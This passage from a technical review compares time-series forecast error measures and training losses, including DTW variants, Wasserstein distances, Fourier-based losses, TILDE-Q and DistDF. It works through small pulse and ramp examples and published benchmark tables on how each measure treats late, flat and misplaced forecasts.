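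The test compared the forecast whose three fast streams came 0.7 to 2.2 days early with a constant 432 km/s, which never crosses the threshold and so amounts to a forecast of no event. With one-hour windows, the forecast's error was 0.370 and the constant's was 0.305. With 45-hour windows, the errors were 0.184 and 0.230. They were equal at windows of about 20 hours. For the magnetic-field forecast with its 18-hour shift, this happened at about 10 hours.

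The windows could be shorter than the delays because these events last long enough for the forecast and observed events to overlap even when the timing is wrong. An isolated pulse needs a longer window. If the pulse is forecast k steps late and the window has n steps, with n at least k, the skill relative to a forecast of no event is 1 − 2k/n, ignoring the edges of the horizon. The forecast therefore beats the empty one only when the window is more than twice as long as the delay. Unlike with the band, the score then improves gradually as the delay shrinks. With very long windows, though, it measures little beyond the total number of event hours. The score also can't be used directly for training, because a small change in a forecast value rarely moves that value across the threshold.

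Window scores still partly reward smooth forecasts. In *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, Antonio (2026) worked out which forecasts maximise two of these scores. Both compare event shares within neighbourhoods on a map, but they divide the squared error by different reference values. For the Brier Divergence Skill Score, the highest-scoring forecast has R times the observed variation in those shares, where R is the correlation between the forecast and observed shares. Goeber and Wilson found the same result for squared error without windows.

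The Fractions Skill Score, the more widely used of the two, also rewards forecasts that vary too little, but less strongly. With a correlation of R = 0.5 and shares that vary by twice their mean, Antonio's formula gives the best-scoring forecast 82% of the real variation, compared with 50% for the Brier version. At that correlation, optimal smoothing raises the Brier version by about 0.1 but the Fractions Skill Score by at most about 0.01. As neighbourhoods grow, the best amount of smoothing becomes the same for both.

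Another weakness of the Fractions Skill Score is that it can reward forecasting events too often. When the correlation R between forecast and observed shares is 0.5 and the shares' standard deviation equals their mean, the highest-scoring forecast has 30% too many events. Antonio recommends defining an event by a percentile of each map, so that the forecast and the observations have the same number of events. The analysis changes the mean, variation and correlation one at a time, but Antonio accepts that they often change together in real forecasts.

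### Measuring the delay itself

A forecaster can also report the timing error separately, in hours. The simplest version, used by flood forecasters, is the difference between the predicted and actual peak hours. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, used it for day-long forecasts of Panama's electricity demand. Over 31 days, their neural network had a median error of 0 hours and predicted the exact peak hour on 51.6% of days. Repeating the previous week's demand gave the same two figures. When daily demand is this regular, the peak-hour error is a poor guide to a model's quality. The measure is also coarse. Three training runs of the same network, differing only in random starting values, predicted the exact hour on 53%, 53% and 67% of 30 days.

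Because peak-hour error is coarse, *SPLICE* uses centroid error, the distance between centres of mass. When it compared two versions of a gap-filling model, their peak-hour errors were identical on 40–60% of days. Their centroid errors, measured after subtracting each day's minimum, were never exactly tied on 946 pairs of days. Two random guesses would be 6 hours apart on average.

On four of the eleven datasets, the version of the model with the lower centroid error had the higher squared error. The same was true on four of eight datasets in a second comparison, which used another version of the model. The median difference in timing there was about 16 minutes, which would hardly matter to an hourly schedule.

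The centroid is undefined for a flat forecast and describes a day with two peaks badly. If demand has equal peaks at 08:00 and 18:00, the centroid is at 13:00, so a forecast with a single peak at 13:00 has no timing error by this measure.

Event scores handle several peaks by matching them one at a time. *PeakFocus* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each real peak with at most one forecast peak within an hour of it, taking the closest pairs first. It then reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real peaks the model found with the share of its forecast peaks that were real. Its model, trained to predict both the timing and height of peaks, had an F1 of 0.756 on two-week forecasts for a regional grid, compared with 0.708 for the next best. It also had the lowest mean squared error there (0.221, against 0.260).

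On a noisier set of consumer data, PeakFocus again had the highest F1, at 0.747, but its squared error was 0.443. A competing model, TimeMixer, had a lower squared error, 0.344, and an F1 of 0.711.

Yu and colleagues measure errors in peak height only on the matched pairs. This keeps timing errors out of the height score, but a model that finds few peaks is judged only on those few. On the consumer data, STID had the lowest height error but an F1 of only 0.377.

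### Choosing w

The limit w should depend on how the forecast will be used. Haben and colleagues would choose w to maximise the reduction in peak demand that a battery can achieve. If w is too small, a planner may reject batteries for homes where they would work, and if it is too large, forecasts that don't help schedule the battery score well.

*Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting in the Context of Energy Management Optimization* (2020) tested this in simulations of 100 households. The forecasts came from the most similar past days, with similarity measured by the reordering error at various limits. With the best limit, the average household's peak load was over 22.5% lower than when plain Euclidean distance selected the days. No limit gave a significant improvement when the goal was to cut costs or use more of the household's own energy. A household on a time-of-use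 tariff would have little reason to prefer this measure, even though the household's forecasts suffer from the same double penalty.

Classification papers usually choose the width of the DTW band by trying several and keeping the one that labels the most training series correctly. Forecasts have no labels, but if past decisions can be simulated, as in the household study, the limit can be chosen by the cost of those decisions. Otherwise the spacing of events sets an upper bound, because a limit longer than the gap between two peaks allows the forecast of one to match the other. The limit is counted in time steps, so a forecaster who switches from hourly to half-hourly data has to double it to keep the same tolerance.

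Any hard limit makes the score jump when the delay exceeds it. With w = 1, the pulse one step late scores 0 and the pulse two steps late scores 32, twice the score of a forecast of no event. Two models whose typical delays differ by one hour can therefore get very different scores, while a model that cuts its delays from six hours to two scores no better than before. Plotting the score for a range of limits, as Haben and colleagues and Owens both do, shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of w.

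A hard cutoff can do more harm in training. Yu and colleagues train with a bell-shaped weight around each real peak, which is 1 at the peak hour, 0.61 an hour either side and 0 beyond that. When they replaced it with an on-or-off weight, F1 fell on the grid data and dropped to about zero on the consumer data.

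## Shape-based losses without alignment

A warping path lets a training loss compare the shapes of two curves, but computing it takes a table of H × H cells. Several newer losses are designed to capture shape with less computation. They compare the waves that make up each series, its statistics over short stretches, or its distribution across many forecasts. Most of them still penalise a forecast with a late pulse more than a forecast with no pulse.

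### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier transform rewrites a series of H values as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles within the horizon. The coefficient for k cycles is

$$F_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{t=1}^{H} y_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/H}.$$

This is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow. Its length gives the size of the wave, and its direction gives the phase, which sets where the crests fall.

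Moving a series s steps later multiplies its k-th Fourier coefficient by $e^{-2\pi i k s/H}$, a number of magnitude 1, so the coefficient's phase can change but its magnitude stays the same. This rule is exact for a circular shift, in which values pushed off the end of the window re-enter at the start. It also holds exactly for the shifted pulses in the pulse example, because only zeros cross the edge of the window.

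A loss that compares only the lengths therefore ignores timing completely. A squared loss on the full coefficients does the opposite. By Parseval's theorem,

$$\sum_k |\hat F_k - F_k|^2 = \sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2,$$

so it equals the summed squared error. Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss*, prove this for images and conclude that such a loss gains nothing over MSE. *OLMA* (2025), which trains forecasting models on Fourier coefficients alone, cites the same theorem to show that the transform loses no information.

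The last column of the table adds up the absolute lengths of the differences instead of their squares, as the loss FreDF does.

| Forecast | Lengths only, squared | Full coefficients, squared | Full coefficients, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| One step early or late | 0 | 32 | 14.2 |
| Three steps late | 0 | 32 | 14.2 |
| Flat 0.5 | 14 | 14 | 9.9 |
| All zeros | 16 | 16 | 11.3 |
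| Ramp, one step early | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ramp, reversed | 0 | 20 | 7.7 |

On these forecasts, comparing lengths gives the same scores as the sorted-value Wasserstein distance. Both give the reversed ramp a perfect score, because reversing a series in time changes neither its sorted values nor its lengths. The two measures differ when a series has several events. If the real pulses are at steps 4 and 5 and the forecast puts them at steps 4 and 7, the sorted distance is 0 but the loss on lengths is 9.4, because the lengths depend on the spacing between pulses.

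Training on lengths alone would make a half-height pulse at the wrong hour taller without moving it. Yan and colleagues, who forecast rain maps for the next few hours, add a second loss because many different maps share the same lengths. This loss, 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of full coefficients, penalises misplacement. A misplaced pulse has a loss of 1 at any distance, while the flat forecast has a loss of 0.65. Training starts with the correlation loss alone and then uses the length loss increasingly often. On one synthetic and three radar datasets, this produced sharper maps and better meteorological scores than training with MSE, but slightly worse pixel-by-pixel accuracy.

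Another compromise is to ignore phase only for fast waves. Subich and colleagues describe how the weather model NeuralGCM trained on several losses at once, including squared error on a smoothed map and a loss that compared the strength of short waves but not their phase. For electricity demand, such a combination would hold the daily cycle in place and let brief spikes move. But someone must choose the cutoff between slow and fast waves and the weight of each loss.

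### FreDF

*FreDF* (2024) combines the absolute Fourier loss with squared error:

$$\alpha \sum_k |\hat F_k - F_k| + (1-\alpha)\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2.$$

The paper avoids squaring the Fourier part because slow waves are usually much larger than fast ones, which can make training unstable. The fast Fourier transform computes the coefficients in time proportional to H log H.

FreDF still penalizes a shifted forecast. In the pulse example, the Fourier loss of the misplaced pulse is a quarter higher than that of the row of zeros, instead of double. The loss does not grow steadily with the delay. It is 14.2 for a delay of one step, 13.7 for two, 14.2 for three and 11.3 for four. For a single sine wave, the flat forecast has a lower loss than the shifted one when the shift exceeds a sixth of a period, as under MSE.

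The paper argues for the loss on the grounds that MSE ignores the dependence between future steps. On weather data, about 37.5% of the partial correlations between pairs of future steps were above 0.3, while only about 3.6% of those between pairs of Fourier coefficients were above 0.1. The paper proves that the coefficients become uncorrelated as the horizon grows if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

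An, You and colleagues (2025), in *FreDN*, reject this explanation because they say a linear transformation preserves correlation. That goes too far, since principal component analysis is also linear and is designed to remove correlation. *DistDF* raises a better objection, that the theorem covers correlation across all windows, whereas the argument needs the coefficients to be uncorrelated given the history. On traffic data, the Fourier transform reduced this conditional correlation but did not eliminate it.

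Parseval's theorem also implies that switching to Fourier coefficients would change nothing under a squared loss, however uncorrelated they were, so any benefit must depend on the absolute value. An and colleagues look for an explanation in the gradient. The gradient for each frequency is proportional to its error under squared error, but has the same magnitude under the absolute loss however small the error is. With the absolute loss, a small error in a fast ripple therefore affects training as much as a large error in the daily cycle. This fits an example in the FreDF paper, where a model trained on MSE followed the general trend but missed the fast variation.

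Training on the Fourier loss gives modest but consistent gains over training on squared error. The paper compared iTransformer trained on squared error, on the Fourier loss and on both, averaging the test MSE over horizons of 96 to 720 steps. On ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, the MSE was 0.414 with squared error, 0.392 with the Fourier loss and 0.391 with both. On ETTh1, which has hourly readings, the corresponding values were 0.449, 0.437 and 0.437. Adding squared error to the Fourier loss made almost no difference. On ETTm1, the Fourier loss with 30% of the training data did about as well as squared error with all of it.

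### TILDE-Q

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *TILDE-Q*, set out to build a loss that tolerates distortions of a curve as long as its shape survives. They list six distortions and reject three as training targets. A loss that ignored uniform stretching in time would accept a daily cycle of the wrong length. A loss that allowed a different amplification or stretch at every step, without limit, would be zero for almost any forecast. That leaves three distortions to tolerate:

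- **Amplitude shift:** the forecast is too high or too low by the same amount at every step.
- **Phase shift:** the forecast is early or late.
- **Uniform amplification:** the forecast is the true curve multiplied by a constant.

The loss has three terms. The offset term takes the difference d between the two series at each step and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

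$$H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left|\frac1H - \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}\right|.$$

If the forecast is wrong by the same amount at every step, all the shares equal 1/H and the term is zero. The early ramp is 1 too high at every step, so it gets a perfect score of 0, while the reversed ramp scores 4.9.

The Fourier term penalises the difference between the forecast and the outcome at the frequencies where the outcome has its largest coefficients. At all other frequencies, it penalises any component in the forecast, to suppress noise.

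The lag term uses the normalised cross-correlation, which measures how well two series match at each possible time shift. The term compares how well the outcome matches itself with how well it matches the forecast.

The table shows the three terms for the pulse example. Here d is the outcome minus the forecast, the Fourier and lag terms are squared, and the Fourier term is on the same scale as the summed squared error. The correlation of the zero forecast is undefined and is set to 0.

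| Forecast | Offset term | Fourier term | Lag term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 6.2 | 4 | 0 |
| One step early or late | 12.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Three steps late | 12.4 | 32 | 2 |
| Flat 0.5 | 12.2 | 14 | 1.3 |
| All zeros | 12.2 | 16 | 1 |

Every term ranks the misplaced pulse below the forecast of no event, so TILDE-Q does not tolerate the phase shift as intended. The Fourier term subtracts full coefficients, including their phases, and reduces to squared error in this example because every frequency counts as dominant. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the Fourier term is not completely insensitive to phase, and added the lag term for that reason. But the outcome matches itself best at a lag of zero and matches a late pulse best at a lag of one, so the lag term penalises the delay too. Comparing the outcome's autocorrelation with the forecast's autocorrelation would have removed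 this penalty.

The offset term also treats positive and negative errors unequally. If d is forecast minus outcome, the row of zeros scores only 2.0, while the misplaced pulse still scores 12.4. The Fourier term can reward blurring. If the real pulse had a height of 2, none of its coefficients would pass the cutoff of √H, and the loss would treat only the minimum number of frequencies, about √H, as dominant. It would then penalize a perfect forecast for the remaining frequencies, which make its peak sharp.

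Lee and colleagues tested the loss in two ways. In the first, they trained a small recurrent network on three datasets, including the heartbeat recordings from the DILATE experiments, and repeated each run ten times. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Dataset | Scored on | Trained on MSE | Trained on DILATE | Trained on TILDE-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | MSE | 0.0107 | 0.0130 | 0.0119 |
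| | DTW | 3.51 | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| | TDI | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| ECG5000 | MSE | 0.215 | 0.827 | 0.214 |
| | DTW | 1.97 | 3.96 | 1.96 |
| | TDI | 0.84 | 2.03 | 0.77 |
| Traffic | MSE | 0.0070 | 0.0095 | 0.0072 |
| | DTW | 1.463 | 1.693 | 1.460 |
| | TDI | 0.234 | 0.281 | 0.228 |

TILDE-Q had the lowest DTW on all three datasets, but it beat MSE by less than 1% on the two real ones. On the synthetic data, it improved DTW by 6% but worsened the timing index TDI by 11%. DILATE did badly on the heartbeat data, although Le Guen and Thome had found that it improved both DTW and TDI there. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result to DILATE's sensitivity to noise.

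The larger test covered eight recent models and six public datasets. Training on TILDE-Q lowered the average MSE by 2.1% (iTransformer) to 8.9% (Crossformer) compared with training on MSE. The test scored the models only on MSE and mean absolute error, so it doesn't show whether timing improved.

### The patch-wise structural loss

Kudrat, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-wise Structural Loss for Time Series Forecasting*, compare short overlapping stretches of the two series, called patches. The Fourier transform of the outcome picks the patch length, which is half the strongest cycle, up to a limit. For hourly data with a daily cycle, each patch covers 12 hours and a new one starts every 6. Within each patch, the loss has three terms:

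- **Correlation:** 1 minus the correlation between the forecast and the outcome.
- **Variance:** both series go through a softmax, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the two sets of shares differ.
- **Mean:** the absolute difference between the two averages.

Treating the eight steps of the pulse example as a single patch gives these scores.

| Forecast | Correlation | Variance | Mean |
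|---|---|---|---|
| Half height, on time | 0 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Any misplaced pulse | 1.14 | 3.48 | 0 |
| Flat 0.5 | undefined | 1.50 | 0 |
| All zeros | undefined | 1.50 | 0.5 |

Only the mean term is unaffected by a shift within the patch, and it would also be unaffected by any other rearrangement there. Despite its name, the variance term uses a divergence that compares the shares hour by hour, so a misplaced pulse gets the worst score even though it has the same variance as the outcome. Yan and colleagues propose a score for rain maps that tolerates movement within a patch by comparing how many values fall into each size range, not where they occur.

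Kudrat and colleagues add the three terms to MSE and rebalance their weights during training so that no term's gradient dominates. Across five models, seven datasets and four horizons, the combined loss beat MSE alone in 134 of 140 cases. DLinear, a simple linear model, improved most, with its MSE falling by 5.2% on average. The patches and the balancing both matter. At a horizon of 720 on ETTh1, DLinear's error was 0.504 when trained on MSE and 0.463 with the full loss. Removing the patches from the full loss raised the error to 0.522, and fixing the weights raised it to 0.528, both worse than MSE alone.

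### DistDF

DistDF uses a Wasserstein distance, but not the sorted-value kind, which compares the values within one series. It joins each history to its future to form one long vector, so that every window of data becomes a single point in a space with one dimension per time step. The distance measures how far the cloud of real points must move to match the cloud of forecast points. To avoid solving a transport problem, the method treats both clouds as Gaussian, which gives a formula in terms of their means μ and covariance matrices Σ:

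$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\hat\Sigma + \Sigma - 2\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

Like the sliced distance, this one does not tolerate a consistent shift within a window. In the pulse example, a forecast that is always one step late and a forecast that is always three steps late both have a distance of 32, the same as their summed squared error.

Like the sliced distance, the DistDF distance also does poorly at detecting errors that vary from day to day, even though it includes the histories. Suppose the history is a single number, 0 before a day with the peak at step 4 and 1 before a day with the peak at step 5, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecast that swaps the two peak positions every day has a summed squared error of 32 per day. Its DistDF distance is only 1, because the smallest change that makes the clouds match alters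 the histories and leaves the peaks alone.

Because of this problem, the paper keeps MSE in the loss. The distance works best with a small weight, between 0.001 and 0.1 in most tests. For the Fredformer model on electricity data, the error was 0.191 with MSE alone, 0.181 with a weight of 0.002 on the distance, and 0.239 with the distance alone.

### Head-to-head results

The DistDF paper also compared several losses on the same model. The table gives Fredformer's test MSE, averaged over four horizons.

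| Dataset | MSE | Soft-DTW | DILATE | FreDF | DistDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.387 | 0.397 | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.378 |
| ETTh1 | 0.447 | 0.460 | 0.453 | 0.438 | 0.430 |
| Electricity | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.187 | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| Weather | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.255 |

Kudrat and colleagues ran a similar comparison with iTransformer. Averaged over the four horizons on ETTh1, the MSE was 0.457 after training on MSE, 0.455 with TILDE-Q, 0.443 with FreDF and 0.440 with their own loss. On ETTm1 the figures were 0.408, 0.405, 0.404 and 0.396, in the same order. In both papers the new loss performed best, and its developers had tuned it for the test.

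Both comparisons score the models on MSE and mean absolute error. A model trained on a different loss can have a lower MSE on new data than one trained on MSE, because training minimises the error on past data, and an extra term in the loss can steer the model towards patterns that carry over to new data. This result is useful to anyone who wants a lower MSE, but it is weak evidence about shape and no evidence about timing, because a model can also lower its MSE by flattening peaks that it cannot time. The comparisons also put soft-DTW and DILATE at a disadvantage, since those losses are designed to accept a higher squared error in exchange for better shape.

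### Cost, gradients and the families in use

The survey by Wang and colleagues compares 24 losses, including MSE, and shows how the field has moved away from alignment. The most recent alignment loss it covers dates from 2021, and all the losses from 2025 and 2026 belong to the survey's other three families: likelihood estimation, distribution balancing and conditional generation. The survey lists plain DTW as the only loss that software cannot differentiate automatically. None of the four alignment losses has a closed-form solution, whereas FreDF, the patch-wise loss and DistDF all do.

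A closed-form loss can take more or less computation than soft-DTW. For a horizon of 720, FreDF needs about 6,800 basic steps, while soft-DTW fills 518,400 cells. With a history of 96 steps, DistDF has covariance matrices of 816 by 816 entries, and computing a matrix square root of that size directly takes roughly 540 million basic steps. That covers a whole batch of windows, and graphics processors handle such matrices well, but it is still far more arithmetic than 32 soft-DTW tables need. Alignment may also come to need less computation, since Wang and colleagues cite a variant of soft-DTW whose computation grows only in proportion to the horizon H.

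The boundaries between the families are loose. Wang and colleagues class the patch-wise loss as distribution balancing, while the DistDF paper calls it shape alignment. The likelihood family includes FreDF and other losses that transform both series before comparing them. One of these, TDAlign, compares step-to-step changes. In the pulse example, the squared version of that comparison gives 32 for the row of zeros, 64 for the pulse three steps late and 96 for the pulse one step late. The forecast that is one step late therefore has a larger error than the one three steps late, and three times the error of forecasting no event.

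Conditional generation differs most from the other approaches because the model learns to produce a possible future instead of a single best curve. Some models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a forecast. Others generate the series one value or one patch at a time, each conditioned on what came before. They can train on ordinary squared error on the noise or the next value and still produce sharp trajectories. The extra computation comes mainly during forecasting, because the model has to run many times.

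## The measures compared

The table shows the scores from the pulse and ramp examples. Each row has its own scale, so only scores within a row are comparable. A perfect forecast scores 0 in every row except DILATE's, where it scores 0.02.

| Measure | Half height | One early | One late | Three late | Flat 0.5 | All zeros | Early ramp | Reversed ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
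| DTW | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Soft-DTW divergence, γ = 1 | 4.00 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 2.96 | 13.64 | 14.48 | 2.20 | 20.58 |
| DILATE, γ = 0.01, α = 0.5 | 2.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 7.00 | 8.13 | 1.09 | 10.02 |
| Sorted-value Wasserstein | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Time-axis Wasserstein, in steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | undefined | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Banded DTW, w = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 14 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
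| Reordering, w = 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Amerced DTW, ω = 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| FreDF's Fourier loss | 5.7 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 2 | 7.7 |

### Late, early, flat and reversed forecasts

Under squared error and FreDF's Fourier loss, a forecast of no event scores better than a full pulse that is one hour off. The misplaced pulse scores better under every other measure that can score a forecast of no event. A pulse three hours late still scores better than no event under DTW, the soft-DTW divergence, DILATE and the sorted-value distance. It scores worse under the two measures with a one-step limit and under amerced DTW, which at this setting adds 8 for each hour of delay, so a two-hour delay ties with a forecast of no event.

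Under the time-axis distance, the flat forecast scores 2 and the pulse three hours late scores 3, so the flat forecast ranks ahead. This ranking depends on the length of the window. If the horizon were 24 steps and the event still came at step 4, the flat forecast would score 9 and the late pulse would still score 3.

Four measures rise steadily with the delay: the time-axis distance, amerced DTW, the soft-DTW divergence and DILATE. A three-hour delay scores three times as much as a one-hour delay under the time-axis distance and amerced DTW, about seven times as much under DILATE and about eleven times as much under the soft-DTW divergence. Halving the height of the peak scores half as much as a one-hour delay under amerced DTW, but more than a three-hour delay under the soft-DTW divergence and DILATE. The relative weight of delay and size depends on γ, α, ω and the units of the data, so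 someone who keeps the default settings may not realise that they have chosen a weighting.

No measure in the table distinguishes early from late, apart from small edge effects in the soft-DTW and DILATE rows. A user can build a preference for early or late pulses into DILATE, the time-axis distance and banded DTW, but this is harder with amerced DTW. Early and late pulses each need as many vertical as horizontal moves through the alignment grid, so penalizing the two kinds of move differently would still give both pulses the same score.

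The flat forecast scores better than every misplaced pulse under squared error and the Fourier loss, and the reversed ramp gets a perfect score under the sorted-value distance. The time-axis distance ranks the ramps correctly but does not penalize the half-height pulse for its missing height.

### Keeping order and dropping it

DTW and the sorted-value distance give identical scores in all six pulse columns and differ on both ramps. Both match each outcome value to a similar forecast value, regardless of the hour. DTW keeps the values in time order but can use one more than once, while sorting ignores time order and uses each value exactly once.

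For a single pulse surrounded by zeros, the two rules have the same effect. Stretching the zeros before the pulse and shrinking those after it moves the pulse, and so does swapping it with a zero. The values of a ramp are all different, so repeating them helps match only the early ramp, and reordering them helps match only the reversed ramp.

Reshaping one sandpile into another is a much better analogy for the Wasserstein distances than for DTW, although the survey by Wang and colleagues uses it to introduce DTW. Reshaping a sandpile preserves the amount of sand, whereas DTW can match one hour of high demand with six without adding to the distance.

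DTW therefore misses the six-hour block of 4s, and the sorted distance misses the reversed ramp. Reporting both scores would not recover the timing. Of the 21 single-block forecasts with a DTW distance of zero, six also have a sorted distance of zero. They are the one-hour pulses at steps 2 to 7, and five of them are at the wrong hour.

### Computing cost, gradients and settings

The next table gives the approximate number of basic steps for one series at a horizon of 720.

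| Measure | Steps | Memory | Gradient | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 720 | 720 values | Points to the right hour | None |
| DTW | 518,400 | Two rows, or the full table for the path | Jumps at ties; zero for a misplaced pulse | None |
| Soft-DTW | 1,036,800, forward and back | Full table | Smooth; almost zero for a misplaced pulse | γ |
| DILATE | Several passes of 518,400 | Several full tables | Smooth; almost zero for a misplaced pulse | γ, α, penalty matrix |
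| Sorted-value Wasserstein | 6,800 | 720 values | Jumps at ties; contains no timing | None |
| Time-axis Wasserstein | 720 | 720 values | Points to the right hour | Zero level, weight of the size term |
| Banded DTW, w = 3 | 5,028 | Two short rows | Zero within the limit | w |
| Reordering | 373 million | Full table | Zero within the limit | w, power |
| Amerced DTW | 518,400 | Two rows, or the full table for the path | Jumps at ties; zero for a misplaced pulse | ω |
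| FreDF's Fourier loss | 6,800 | 720 values | Does not shrink as the error shrinks | α |

Memory can matter as much as time when a model trains on soft-DTW. One table of 720 by 720 cells takes about 2 MB in single precision. The electricity-transformer data has seven variables, so a batch of 32 windows needs 224 such tables, or about 460 MB. The backward pass and DILATE's second derivatives add more.

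Published values of the same measure often cannot be compared, particularly for DTW, which has hidden settings. Viswanath and colleagues divide the total by the length of the path so that forecasts of different lengths share a scale. For the row of zeros in the pulse example, every best path has a total of 16, but the paths have between 8 and 15 cells. The normalised score can therefore range from 1.07 to 2, depending on how the software breaks ties between them.

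#### Running times in practice

Most published timings come from searches that compare one series with many others to find the most similar. *SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) corrects a model's forecast by looking up similar stretches of past data. The paper compares two ways of searching a pool of 200 candidates for a 96-step forecast. One uses the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared error) between the model's internal representations of the series, and the other uses DTW on the raw series.

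| Data | Euclidean | DTW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | 2 min 4 s | 52 min 24 s | 25.4 |
| US births | 17 s | 4 min 6 s | 14.5 |

The forecasts were about equally accurate. Each had the lower mean squared error on one of the two datasets, by 0.001. With a pool of 10,000 candidates, the DTW runs had not finished after four and a half hours. Do and colleagues point out that the comparison changes the representation as well as the distance, so it does not isolate the time added by warping. The times also cover the whole evaluation, so any work common to both runs makes the ratio smaller than it would be for the search alone.

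*Retrieval Over Training* (2026), which selects anomaly detectors for a new series by finding similar series in a pool, reports a much larger gap. Searching the pool took 1.20 seconds with Euclidean distance and 11 hours and 43 minutes with DTW using a 10% band, about 35,000 times as long. When the band is a fixed percentage of the series length, DTW's computation still grows with the square of the length, so the gap widens for longer series. Differences between the two programs may also account for some of the gap.

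Search programs can skip some DTW calculations, but forecasters cannot, because they need the actual distance for every forecast. *WETW* (2026), which proposes a faster DTW search, tests it against methods that first compute a quick lower bound on each candidate's distance and run DTW only if that bound is below the smallest distance found so far.

An evaluation compares each forecast with only one outcome. The last fifth of ETTh1 contains about 2,800 windows of 720 steps, or roughly 19,000 series across the seven variables. Scoring them all by DTW means filling about 10 billion cells. Compiled code on one processor core can probably do this in under a minute, so computing time is a weak reason for leaving DTW out of an evaluation.

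In training, however, the calculation is repeated for every window on every pass through the data. Kudrat and colleagues attribute the poor scaling of soft-DTW and DILATE to the amount of computation they require. *Electric Vehicle Identification from Behind Smart Meter Data* (2025) reports that training a network with soft-DTW as the loss was computationally demanding on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and difficult because the loss sometimes became negative.

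Reinforcement learning does not need a gradient of the measure. The model produces forecasts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored well. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) trained a language model to forecast this way and compared four scores as the reward, using exchange rate, air quality and stock data. Mean squared error worked best and mean absolute error came second, while DTW gave limited gains. The paper suggests that DTW may weaken pointwise accuracy. A DTW reward would also ignore delays, as a DTW loss does.

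### Rankings of real models

A June 2026 paper on a new forecast score contains one of the few published tables with MSE, DTW, the temporal distortion index (TDI) and a Wasserstein distance for the same models. It covers five Transformer neural networks, tested on weekly flu rates forecast 60 weeks ahead and on the daily exchange rates of eight currencies forecast 192 days ahead. Lower is better on every measure.

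| Model | Flu: MSE | Flu: DTW | Flu: TDI | Flu: W2 | Exchange: MSE | Exchange: DTW | Exchange: TDI | Exchange: W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 2.18 | 8.35 | 4.30 | 4.71 | 0.179 | 4.48 | 49.8 | 12.63 |
| FEDformer | 2.71 | 8.70 | 6.02 | 3.41 | 0.262 | 5.02 | 52.1 | 5.72 |
| Autoformer | 3.03 | 10.25 | 6.47 | 3.62 | 0.337 | 5.53 | 47.0 | 6.67 |
| Transformer | 5.34 | 14.96 | 9.99 | 4.98 | 1.123 | 10.02 | 46.9 | 9.74 |
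| Informer | 7.22 | 18.38 | 7.49 | 5.49 | 2.852 | 18.77 | 28.9 | 8.75 |

DTW and MSE rank the five models in the same order on both datasets, probably because the models' errors differ by more than warping removes. The worst model's root mean squared error was about twice the best model's on flu and four times on exchange rates, while warping lowered the pointwise error by only 10% to 30%, if the DTW figures are square roots of summed squares for one variable at a time. In that case, most of the error came from forecasts at the wrong level, which warping does little to correct.

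TDI agrees with MSE on the three best flu models but almost reverses MSE's ranking on exchange rates, where Informer has the lowest TDI and sixteen times PatchTST's MSE. This looks similar to the pulse example, where the flat forecast got a perfect timing score, so Informer's low TDI may result from its bad forecasts.

#### What the W2 column contains

The W2 column cannot be the averaged sorted-value distance, which never exceeds the root mean squared error. For PatchTST on exchange rates, that error was 0.403, but the table lists a W2 of 12.63. Without averaging, the maximum is still only 5.6 for one currency over 192 days. Pooling all eight currencies without averaging raises it to 15.8, which would allow 12.63. But then wrong values, as opposed to values in the wrong order, would account for 58% of PatchTST's squared error and only about 2% of Informer's, which is hard to believe because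 Informer is the much worse model.

The new score uses delay embedding to turn each series into a path through space, where a repeating cycle becomes a loop, and compares the forecast's loops with the outcome's. The W2 column could be a Wasserstein distance between these two sets of loops, which is a standard calculation, but the reported loop sizes limit that distance to about 5.6 for the model called Transformer, and the table gives 9.74. The W2 figures would be plausible as distances along the time axis, measured in steps, but the developers describe the column as a distance between distributions. None of the usual definitions fits well, so PatchTST's poor W2 is not evidence about its sorted values.

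#### The heartbeat test

The developers also damaged an artificial heartbeat signal in four ways and scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. One version of the score compares only the loops. The other multiplies that score by a factor that reflects whether the strongest loop occurs at the right time.

| Forecast | MSE | Loops only | Loops and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed until the beats flatten | 0.0110 | 0.12 | 0 |
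| Every beat at a quarter of its height | 0.0081 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
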